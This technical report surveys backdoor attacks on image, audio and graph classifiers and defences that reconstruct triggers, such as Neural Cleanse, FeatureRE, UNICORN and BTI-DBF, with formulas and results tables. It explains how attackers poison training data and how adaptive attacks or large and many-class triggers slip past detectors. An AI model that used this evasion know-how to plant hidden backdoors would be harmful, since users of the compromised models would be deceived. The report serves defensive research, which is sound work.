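# Detecting and removing backdoors in trained models: results on images, and whether they hold for audio and graphs

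## What a backdoored model is and what its user can check

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output an attacker chose beforehand. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, that output is usually one fixed class, called the target label. Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, by controlling the training itself, or by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

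Research on backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers, and most defences were developed for them too. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most remedies target convolutional image networks and triggers with a fixed pattern. Attackers can also backdoor models that process speech, text, graphs or software files, and a defence's success on images is a poor guide to how well it will work on these models. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, tested detectors on more than 19,000 trained models of many kinds, about half of them backdoored. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a detection technique that works on one type of data often fails on another, and that adapting it took the teams significant work.

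### The user's position

Someone who downloads a trained classifier from a public repository such as Hugging Face typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights, as *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out. The obvious check is to measure the model's accuracy on some labelled examples.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the backdoor attack, describes a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore designs the model to stay above that threshold while misclassifying any input that carries the trigger. The paper's street-sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, and it reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow Post-it note stuck to a stop sign. Retraining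 for a new task did not remove the backdoor. After the researchers retrained a backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

The two goals fit into one training objective, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, write as a sum:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{clean}}\,\ell(F_w(x),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\mathbb{E}_{(x',y_t)\sim D_{poison}}\,\ell(F_w(x'),\,y_t)$$

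$F_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the given label. The first term is the average loss on clean examples $x$ with their true labels $y$. The second is the average loss on triggered examples $x'$, all of which have the target label $y_t$. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

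An attacker who can only add data controls $\lambda$ indirectly, through the share of poisoned examples. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set carries the trigger, ordinary training on the mixture is equivalent to using $\lambda = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Very small values are enough. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) poisoned 300 of 50,000 training images ($\lambda \approx 0.006$), and the trigger then worked on every test image in both image datasets they tried. Even with 850 poisoned images, one of their networks averaged 89.74% accuracy on clean images, against 89.99% for networks trained on clean data, a gap smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

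Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored model as two networks side by side. One classifies the input, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network when the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to use training to find weights that make the one network do both.

### The attacks that defences face

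Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers, sort attacks by how the trigger looks and how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. A handful of types recur in the defence literature:

- A patch attack stamps a small block of pixels onto the image; later papers use "BadNets" as the name for this attack.
- A blended attack mixes a faint pattern or second picture into the whole image.
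- A warped attack, of which WaNet is the usual example, bends the whole image very slightly, so that the distortion is the same each time but the changed pixels depend on the picture.
- A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on training examples that already belong to the target class, and leaves their labels correct.
- An input-specific attack computes a new trigger for each input, so that no single pattern activates the backdoor everywhere.

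These categories overlap. "Clean-label" describes how the attacker treats the labels, not how the trigger looks. The SIG attack, for instance, is clean-label and also spreads a faint wave pattern over the whole image. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they don't require the attacker to control the labelling.

Most of these attacks make the model give the target label to an input of any class. The TrojAI test team also planted narrower backdoors, which worked only for one source class, one position in the image, or one trigger colour. To teach a model such a condition, the team put the same patch on training images of other classes and kept their correct labels. Such a model contains no single pattern that moves every class to the target, so a defender who looks for one would not find it.

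### Where a defence can act

Wu and colleagues distinguish four stages at which a defender can act. Before training, the defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor; *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for models that forecast time series, works this way. After training, the defender can examine or repair the model. At run time, a filter can inspect each input, for example by superimposing other images on it and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable.

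The downloader cannot use the first two kinds of defence, because they need the training data or control over the training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a study of language models, calls someone in this position the model recipient, as opposed to the model trainer. The downloader can still use a run-time filter, but it leaves the backdoor in place and has to work on every input for as long as the model is in use. This report covers model-level defences, which act on the finished model. Nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed in *SoK* are about defences of this kind.

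Model-level defences either diagnose a model or clean it. Diagnosis means deciding whether the model has a backdoor, and sometimes also naming the target label. Cleaning means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. According to the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a user can either diagnose a model first and then discard or clean it if the diagnosis indicates a backdoor, or clean it without a diagnosis.

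A diagnosis can miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm, and Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. If a model consistently confuses one class with another, the cause may be a backdoor or just bad training. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model, make diagnosis harder still, because a patch that fools such a model looks much like a trigger from the outside. The programme also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that a model learns from shortcuts in its data without any attacker, such as cows that always stand on grass.

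A user can clean a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues state that cleaning always reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The user loses that accuracy even if the model had no backdoor, and cleaning may not remove a backdoor completely. TrojAI still added cleaning to its tasks in its second phase, partly because discarding an expensive model on suspicion is often impractical.

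### What the defender holds

Which methods are open to a defender depends on what they have in hand, and papers differ a good deal in what they assume.

A defender who has only the weights can compute statistics on the parameters without running the model. But to tell from these statistics whether a model was backdoored, the TrojAI teams usually needed a collection of reference models already known to be clean or backdoored. A defender can also do some cleaning with the weights alone. CLP, a method included in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, uses the weights to identify suspicious neurons and removes them without needing any data.

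A defender who has the weights and some clean data, meaning trusted examples without triggers, can do far more. They can run the model on real inputs and compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to an input or a weight would move the output. They can then search for a trigger, continue training on clean examples, or remove neurons while measuring the effect on accuracy. Most of the cleaning methods in BackdoorBench need such data. For plain fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues supply 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A real user may not have 2,500 trusted, labelled examples from the right distribution. Zhang and colleagues, working on graphs, also consider a defender who has only a small sample from another public dataset.

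Sometimes the defender has only query access, meaning that the model runs on someone else's server and the defender can send inputs and read the answers. Methods for this setting make different assumptions. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) assumes the defender sees the model's confidence in every class and has clean data amounting to 1% to 10% of the test set. *AEVA* (2021) assumes the defender sees only the final label for each query and has 40 clean images per class, which is 400 images for a ten-class problem and 8,000 for one with 200 classes. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) needs about 30 clean samples in all. A defender with query access can diagnose a model but cannot clean it in the sense used here, because that requires changing its weights. The remaining options are to stop using the model or to filter its inputs.

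### Three measures, and a case where they disagree

Researchers judge a cleaned model by three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels as the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that it labels as their true class.

A triggered input gets only one label, so ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 1, provided that none of the test inputs belonged to the target class in the first place. They can add up to much less. Take 1,000 triggered images, none of them from the target class, and suppose a backdoored model sorts them as in the middle column below. A defender then cleans the model, and the same images come out as in the right-hand column. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

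| The model assigns the image to | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| the target label | 970 | 12 |
| its true class | 20 | 310 |
| some other wrong class | 10 | 678 |

ASR has fallen from 97% to 1.2%, but robust accuracy is 31%, so the model still gets 690 of the 1,000 images wrong. A paper that reported only ASR would make the defence look successful. The attacker can no longer choose the output, but the trigger still makes the model fail more often than not, and any misreading of a stop sign may be enough to cause harm.

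Combined scores can hide this. TrojAI ranked cleaning methods by a score called Fidelity, which multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the share of clean accuracy that survives. If clean accuracy in the example slips from 93% to 91%, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{0.97-0.012}{0.97}\times\frac{0.91}{0.93}\approx 0.97,$$

which is close to a perfect 1. Wu and colleagues introduced a score that does take robust accuracy into account, the robust improvement rate. It adds the gain in robust accuracy to 1, subtracts the loss of clean accuracy, and halves the result. The example scores $(0.29-0.02+1)/2 = 0.635$, on a scale where a defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

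The gap also depends on the dataset. Wu and colleagues plotted ASR against robust accuracy for many pairs of attack and defence, and the sum of the two fell furthest short of 1 on the datasets with the most classes. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, followed by a traffic-sign dataset with 43, CIFAR-100 with 100, and Tiny ImageNet with 200. With more classes, there are more wrong answers a model can give when the trigger no longer works, so a low ASR is weaker evidence of recovery on a 200-class problem than on a ten-class one.

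Measuring ASR and robust accuracy requires triggered inputs, but a person who downloaded the model does not know the trigger. In TrojAI's cleaning rounds, the evaluators had planted the backdoors themselves and kept a set of triggered examples for the final test. An ordinary user can measure little besides clean accuracy, and has to trust that a method that lowered ASR in the laboratory will also lower it for the unknown backdoor in their model.

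### How images, audio and graphs enter a network

A defence that searches for a trigger or changes a network's response to one has to work on the network's numerical inputs, which differ a lot between data types.

A colour image of the size used in CIFAR-10 enters the network as 3,072 pixel values, arranged in three colour channels of 32 rows and 32 columns. The values vary almost continuously, so a small change to any of them gives another valid image, and the network's output responds smoothly. Reese and colleagues point out that this helped methods that reconstruct triggers, because gradients run back to the pixels, whereas text enters a language model as separate tokens. Convolutional networks also apply the same small filters across the whole image, and Koffas and colleagues accordingly found that the patch's position made little difference.

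A digital sound recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. The speech commands that Koffas and colleagues used have 16,000 readings a second, so a one-second recording is 16,000 numbers. Some networks take the waveform directly. Others take a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency that records how much energy each short, overlapping slice of the recording has at each frequency. Koffas and colleagues used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which condense each slice of the spectrogram into a short list of numbers describing the overall shape of its spectrum.

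The same trigger looks different at each step. Their trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds. In the waveform, it changes 320 to 1,280 of the 16,000 readings. In a spectrogram, it is a short bar near the upper edge, similar to a patch on an image. In the MFCCs, it changes most of the coefficients in the time slices it overlaps, because each coefficient is computed from the whole spectrum. A defender searching for a small trigger therefore has to choose which of these forms to measure its size in.

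Graphs depart furthest from images. A graph consists of nodes, edges that connect pairs of nodes, and usually a list of features for each node. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The network receives two tables: an adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and a feature matrix with one row per node. A graph neural network (GNN) then updates each node's representation from those of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. In the graph convolutional network, a common design that Zhang and colleagues describe, one such step for node $v$ is

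$$z_v=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u\,d_v}}\;x_u W\Big)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, and $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one for the node itself. $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that, in the usual choice, replaces negative values by zero.

Take three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, with a single feature each: $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, $x_3=2$. Let $W$ be 1. The end nodes have $d=2$ and the middle one has $d=3$, so

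$$z_1=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{0}{\sqrt6}=0.5,\qquad z_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}+\tfrac{0}{3}+\tfrac{2}{\sqrt6}\approx1.22,\qquad z_3=\tfrac{0}{\sqrt6}+\tfrac{2}{2}=1.$$

Node 2 started at zero and now carries information from both end nodes. After a second step of the same kind, node 1 has the value 0.75, including about 0.33 from node 3, two edges away. The GNN uses these final values directly to classify single nodes, such as papers in a citation network. To classify a whole graph, it first pools them, for instance by adding them up.

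A trigger in a graph may be a change to node features, a change to edges, or a small subgraph that combines both. Adding an edge can change the weights between existing nodes, an effect that pasting a patch over pixels does not have. For example, if a fourth node with feature 0 is attached to node 3, it has nothing to pass on and does not touch node 2. But node 3 now has $d=3$, so its message to node 2 shrinks from $2/\sqrt6$ to $2/3$, and $z_2$ drops from 1.22 to 1.07. An edge is also either present or absent, so a defender cannot adjust the structure in small steps as with pixel values. Koffas and colleagues note that the position of a subgraph trigger cannot even be defined, because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. A defender therefore cannot look for it in a fixed place, such as the bottom right-hand corner of an image.

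## Diagnosing a model by reconstructing its trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Trigger reconstruction, which many papers call trigger inversion, searches for both. The defender takes some clean inputs, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign all of them to one class, and repeats the search for every class. If one class requires a far smaller change than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor with that class as its target.

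*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the first method of this kind, and most later methods extend it or try to fix it. Researchers still use it as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), a study of backdoors in pretrained image encoders, runs it with only small changes.

### How Neural Cleanse searches

Normally it takes a large change to make a classifier mistake every picture for, say, a speed-limit sign. A backdoor provides a shortcut, because adding the trigger is enough for any picture. Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that moves inputs of every class to class $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse relies on the relation

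$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs, because the smallest change that works on all inputs cannot be larger than the trigger. The second assumes that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

The search describes a trigger by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour value for every pixel and channel. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 per pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture at that point. Applying them to an image $x$ gives

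$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

for row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 overwrites it, and 0.5 averages the two. A real patch uses only zeros and ones, but the values in between allow the search to adjust the mask gradually by following gradients. For each candidate class $y_t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

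where $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of clean images and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The last term penalises size. $\lVert m\rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of all mask values, so a solid 4×4 square has size 16. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the result sends more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$. Without such a rule the sizes would not be comparable, since a change that has to move only 60% of the images can be smaller than one that has to move nearly all of them.

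The version in *Poison-then-Hide* runs for up to 300 optimisation steps per class, with the weight on the L1 term fixed at 0.02. It also lightly penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact patches over scattered pixels. It stops early once the model's average confidence in the candidate class reaches 0.99.

This search often finds a trigger hidden among thousands of pixels, even though gradient descent can get stuck. Reese and colleagues summarise a TrojAI study called GRASP that investigated why. It found that a backdoored model's output tends to change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. Approximate versions of the trigger therefore also work to some extent, which gives the search a gradient to follow. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that responded only to an exact trigger would be harder to find.

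### The anomaly index

The search returns a mask for every class, even in a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for when a mask is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares each mask with the median. Let $s_1,\dots,s_N$ be the mask sizes for the $N$ classes and $M$ their median. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances $|s_i-M|$. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

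$$A_i=\frac{|s_i-M|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying the MAD by the constant $1/0.6745=1.4826$ recovers the standard deviation, so the index measures how many standard deviations a class's mask size is from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

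Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives these mask sizes (the figures are invented):

98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104, 12

In order, the two middle values are 99 and 101, so the median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 88, and their median is 3.5. The last class has the index

$$A_{10}=\frac{88}{1.4826\times3.5}=\frac{88}{5.19}\approx17,$$

far above the threshold. The class with the 110-pixel mask has an index of 1.9 and would not count anyway, because its mask is larger than the median. An ordinary standard deviation would do worse here. The value 12 would inflate it so much that the last class would lie only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

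The rule can miss a backdoor or flag a clean model. If the attacker's trigger were so large that the last mask came out at 92, the index would be 1.5 and the model would pass. If the model were clean and the last mask were 85, the index would be 2.9, and the rule would flag a class whose mask is only 15% smaller than the median. The index depends on how tightly the other sizes cluster as well as on the size of the suspicious mask.

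Under a normal distribution, fewer than 5% of ordinary values have an index above 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model with such an index as more than 95% likely to be backdoored, and Wang, Yao and colleagues interpret an index above 3 in a similar way. But the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 100 models has one, and the test catches all of these but also flags 5% of clean models, then among 10,000 models it flags 100 backdoored ones and 495 clean ones, so only 17% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

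Even the 5% is optimistic, because the test checks every class. Under a normal distribution, each class of a clean model has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. If the classes were independent, a clean model with ten classes would raise at least one false alarm 21% of the time, and one with 43 classes 63% of the time. Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, so these figures show only that false alarms become more likely as the number of classes grows. In practice, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-positive rates. The paper dropped the fixed threshold and instead measured how well the index ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

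### The original results

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. They made four with the BadNets method, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier study of the "Trojan Attack", in which the attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons and then retrains the model, without needing the original training data. The triggers for these two models each covered 7% of the image.

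All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In four of the six, Neural Cleanse flagged only the true target label. It also flagged 23 other labels in the YouTube Face model and one other in the Trojan Square model. The table gives the size of each trigger and the effect of the recommended repair.

| Model | Classes | Size of original trigger | Size of reconstructed mask | ASR before and after repair | Clean accuracy before and after repair |
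|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.90% → 0.57% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.40% → 0.14% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.20% → 6.70% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.03% → 6.09% | 95.69% → 97.38% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.90% → 3.70% | 70.80% → 79.20% |
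| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.60% → 0.00% | 71.40% → 78.80% |

To repair the models, the researchers trained them for one pass on 10% of the training data, or all of it for PubFig. They added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images and kept the correct labels. Training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% in all four BadNets models, so the reconstructed trigger helped there. It made much less difference in the two Trojan models, where clean images alone reduced the ASR to 10.91% and 0%. The researchers did not report robust accuracy.

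The reconstructed triggers in the BadNets models appeared in the right corner of the image and looked roughly like the originals. In the two Trojan models they appeared elsewhere and were 6 to 11 times smaller than the attacker's, because the search had found another pattern that set off the same behaviour. Such a pattern is enough to diagnose the model, but using it to check a repair can be misleading. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to repair Trojan Square by removing 30% of the neurons in its second-to-last layer, the ASR fell to 10.1% with the reconstructed trigger, the only one an ordinary user would have, but was still 87.3% with the attacker's real trigger.

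Six models are too few to estimate an error rate. The four BadNets models also share a trigger that suits the method, because the mask and pattern can represent a small solid patch in a fixed place.

### Where the search goes wrong on images

The researchers tested how large a trigger Neural Cleanse could detect. On the traffic-sign model, they gradually enlarged the white square. Once it grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the mask of the target class was no longer unusually small. The limit depends on how large the other masks are. In the model that distinguishes 1,283 faces, reaching the other classes required large changes, so Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. On the ten digits of MNIST, the limit was 18%.

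An attacker can also weaken the outlier test by planting backdoors for many classes, so that no single small mask stands out. In the traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets of separate backdoors, although the search still reconstructed the right trigger for each. When several triggers share a target label, one search finds only one of them. With nine such triggers in different positions, it took three rounds of search and repair to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%.

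Detecting backdoors that work only for one source class, including some in TrojAI, requires a search for every pair of source and target class. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this successfully for one MNIST model, but it multiplies the computing time, which is already long for models with many classes. A full scan of the YouTube Face model, at 14.6 seconds per class, took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and scanning a Trojan model could take up to 17 days. At the same speed per search, covering all 1.6 million ordered pairs of YouTube Face classes would take about nine months.

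To save time, the researchers stopped the search early for most classes and finished it only for the 100 most promising and another 100 chosen at random. The shortened scan of YouTube Face took 1.3 hours and still found the target label, along with nine false positives. This shortcut helps when scanning one class at a time. For pairs of classes, the researchers suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme but did not evaluate it.

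A more basic difficulty is that a single mask and pattern cannot represent a trigger that does not put the same pixels on every image. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each of three attacks and tested Neural Cleanse on them. It detected 19 of the 20 models with a patch trigger, but only 8 of the 20 with a WaNet warp and 2 of the 20 with an Instagram-style colour filter. It raised one false alarm among the 20 clean models in each test.

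Clean models can also have small masks. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. The pattern looked like an airplane, and because the model had learned what airplanes look like, adding this small picture of one was enough to make it classify images as airplanes. *Pick your Poison* also reports the opposite failure, in which the search gets stuck in a poor solution and misses the kind of patch trigger it was built to find.

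Changing the threshold does not fully solve this. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches for a trigger between every pair of classes and uses a threshold of 7. This is not directly comparable to Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2, because the method takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size and omits the factor 1.4826. The threshold easily caught the backdoored pairs in most of the attacks. It failed for WaNet, where clean and backdoored pairs both produced small triggers, and for an attack that gives each class a different target. The backdoored WaNet pairs still scored higher than the clean ones, so a different threshold might have separated them, but a user could not choose it without knowing the attack.

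### Searching inside the network

The later methods also examine the model's features, the values its inner layers compute from an input. Two triggered pictures may share no altered pixels and still produce similar features, because the model has to detect the trigger in both to give them the same label.

Liu and colleagues published an early method of this kind, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), in 2019. ABS runs the model on a clean picture, records the values in one layer, and then varies one neuron's value while holding the others fixed. In a clean network, one neuron usually has a limited effect that depends on the picture. If pushing a neuron into some range raises the score of the same class for every picture, ABS treats that neuron as a candidate. It then searches for a trigger that drives the neuron into that range, and checks whether the trigger makes the model assign clean pictures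 to that class. ABS can therefore test directly whether a suspicious neuron leads to a working trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse has to compare each class's mask with those of other classes. The candidates also narrow the search to a few classes.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022) tested ABS on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. ABS raised no false alarms and missed only 2 of the 20 BadNets models, but it missed 7 of 20 with a filter trigger, 9 of 20 with WaNet, and 17 of 20 with an input-specific attack. Looking for a single neuron is therefore often not enough to detect complex triggers.

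#### FeatureRE

The same paper introduced FeatureRE, which looks for a group of neurons. The paper found that in backdoored models, a small set of neurons takes nearly the same values for most triggered pictures, whatever else the pictures show, so the shortcut is fixed in feature space even when its pixels vary. Once these neurons have those values, the model gives the target label regardless of the other neurons' values.

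FeatureRE splits the model after its last convolutional layer into a first part $\mathcal A$, which turns a picture into features, and a second part $\mathcal B$, which turns features into a class. It trains a small image-altering network $F$ and a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\;\mathcal L\big(\mathcal B((1-m)\odot a+m\odot t),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad a=\mathcal A(x),\;\; t=\text{mean of } m\odot\mathcal A(F(x))$$

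The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. $F$ alters the clean pictures, and $t$ is the average of the selected features over the altered pictures. The method inserts $t$ into the features of a clean picture and checks whether the model assigns it to class $y_t$. To keep the search from finding something irrelevant, the method requires that the altered pictures stay close to the originals, that their selected features vary little from picture to picture, and that the mask cover at most about 5% of the features. If inserting $t$ makes the model assign more than 80% of the pictures to $y_t$, FeatureRE classifies the model as backdoored.

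With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. It detected 18 of the 20 models backdoored with the filter attack, 18 of the 20 with WaNet and 19 of the 20 with the input-specific attack, and in each case it wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. Reversing the sign of the neurons selected during reconstruction also repairs the model. Over five combinations of dataset and attack, this lowered the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely changed clean accuracy.

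An adaptive attacker can weaken FeatureRE. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training term that entangles the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The change also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and made the trigger a little less reliable. A user who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the drop in clean accuracy. FeatureRE also doesn't reduce the computation needed for scanning, since its algorithm loops over pairs of source and target classes.

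#### UNICORN

UNICORN (2023), from much the same group, keeps Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern but applies them to a transformed version of the picture. A colour filter changes every pixel by a different amount, yet in a suitable representation it may amount to one fixed change. UNICORN writes a triggered picture as

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the picture into another representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. UNICORN does not know the right representation in advance, so it trains two networks to play the parts of $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

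With so much freedom, the search could find a change that causes a misclassification without using the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a constraint, similar to FeatureRE's, that the selected features must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from a different picture. On one network, the reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 94.25% with the constraint and 64.56% without it.

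On ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse worked on 61.90% of held-out images for WaNet and 55.83% for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. UNICORN's triggers worked on 99.95% and 99.33%. In the detection test described above, UNICORN detected all 20 filter models and 18 of the 20 WaNet models, while Neural Cleanse detected 2 and 8. The two methods were equally good on patch triggers, but UNICORN took 2.7 times as long. UNICORN classifies a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any class has an ASR above 90%. This rule produced one false alarm in 20 clean models. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

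#### BTI-DBF

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN all guess a target label and then search for features that lead to it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the features that the model uses for ordinary pictures, because the defender has ordinary pictures to work with. Their method, BTI-DBF, has two steps. The first finds a feature mask $m$ by solving

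$$\min_m\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the two parts of the model, split before its final, fully connected layers. The selected features should be enough to classify clean pictures correctly, and the remaining ones should give wrong answers. The second step trains a network to alter pictures slightly, so that the selected features stay the same and the remaining ones change as much as possible. If the model has a backdoor, these altered pictures should activate it. To find the target label, the defender passes them through the model and sees which class comes up most often.

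BTI-DBF reduces computation time because it does not scan the classes one by one. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time, and the advantage grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues also tested how often each method identified the correct target label, running each method five times on each of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
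|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended (faint picture) | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet (warp) | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware (input-specific) | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack (colour levels) | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Neural Cleanse is perfect on the three attacks with simpler triggers, but on the other three it is little better than guessing, which would give 10%. UNICORN works on WaNet but not on the input-specific attack, which its original tests did not include.

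FeatureRE's results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Its inventors detected 18 of 20 WaNet models, while Xu and colleagues got the right target label in only 18% of runs. The two tests measure different things, since a method can correctly flag a model but identify the wrong target class. In another test by Xu and colleagues, FeatureRE's repair cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.02%, so it can apparently disable a backdoor even when it fails to identify the target label. The same repair left BppAttack's ASR at 100%.

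The comparison includes only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure false alarms. BTI-DBF will also produce altered pictures for a clean model, and the defender must decide whether their labels indicate a backdoor. BTI-DBF also had 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with the 100 that FeatureRE and UNICORN used in their own papers.

When Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the altered pictures with correct labels, the ASR fell below 10% for every attack on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and a 100-class part of ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The repair also worked against two adaptive attacks, one of which trained the model to classify clean pictures correctly from its backdoor features as well. These figures come from researchers testing their own method. Other researchers have since rerun many defences. The results from one such group, Abad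 and colleagues, are in the section on how to weigh the reported success on images.

### What these methods assume about the input

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF look for the shortcut in different places, but their designs all depend on properties of images. A defender should check four conditions before using any of them on another data type or on an unusual image model.

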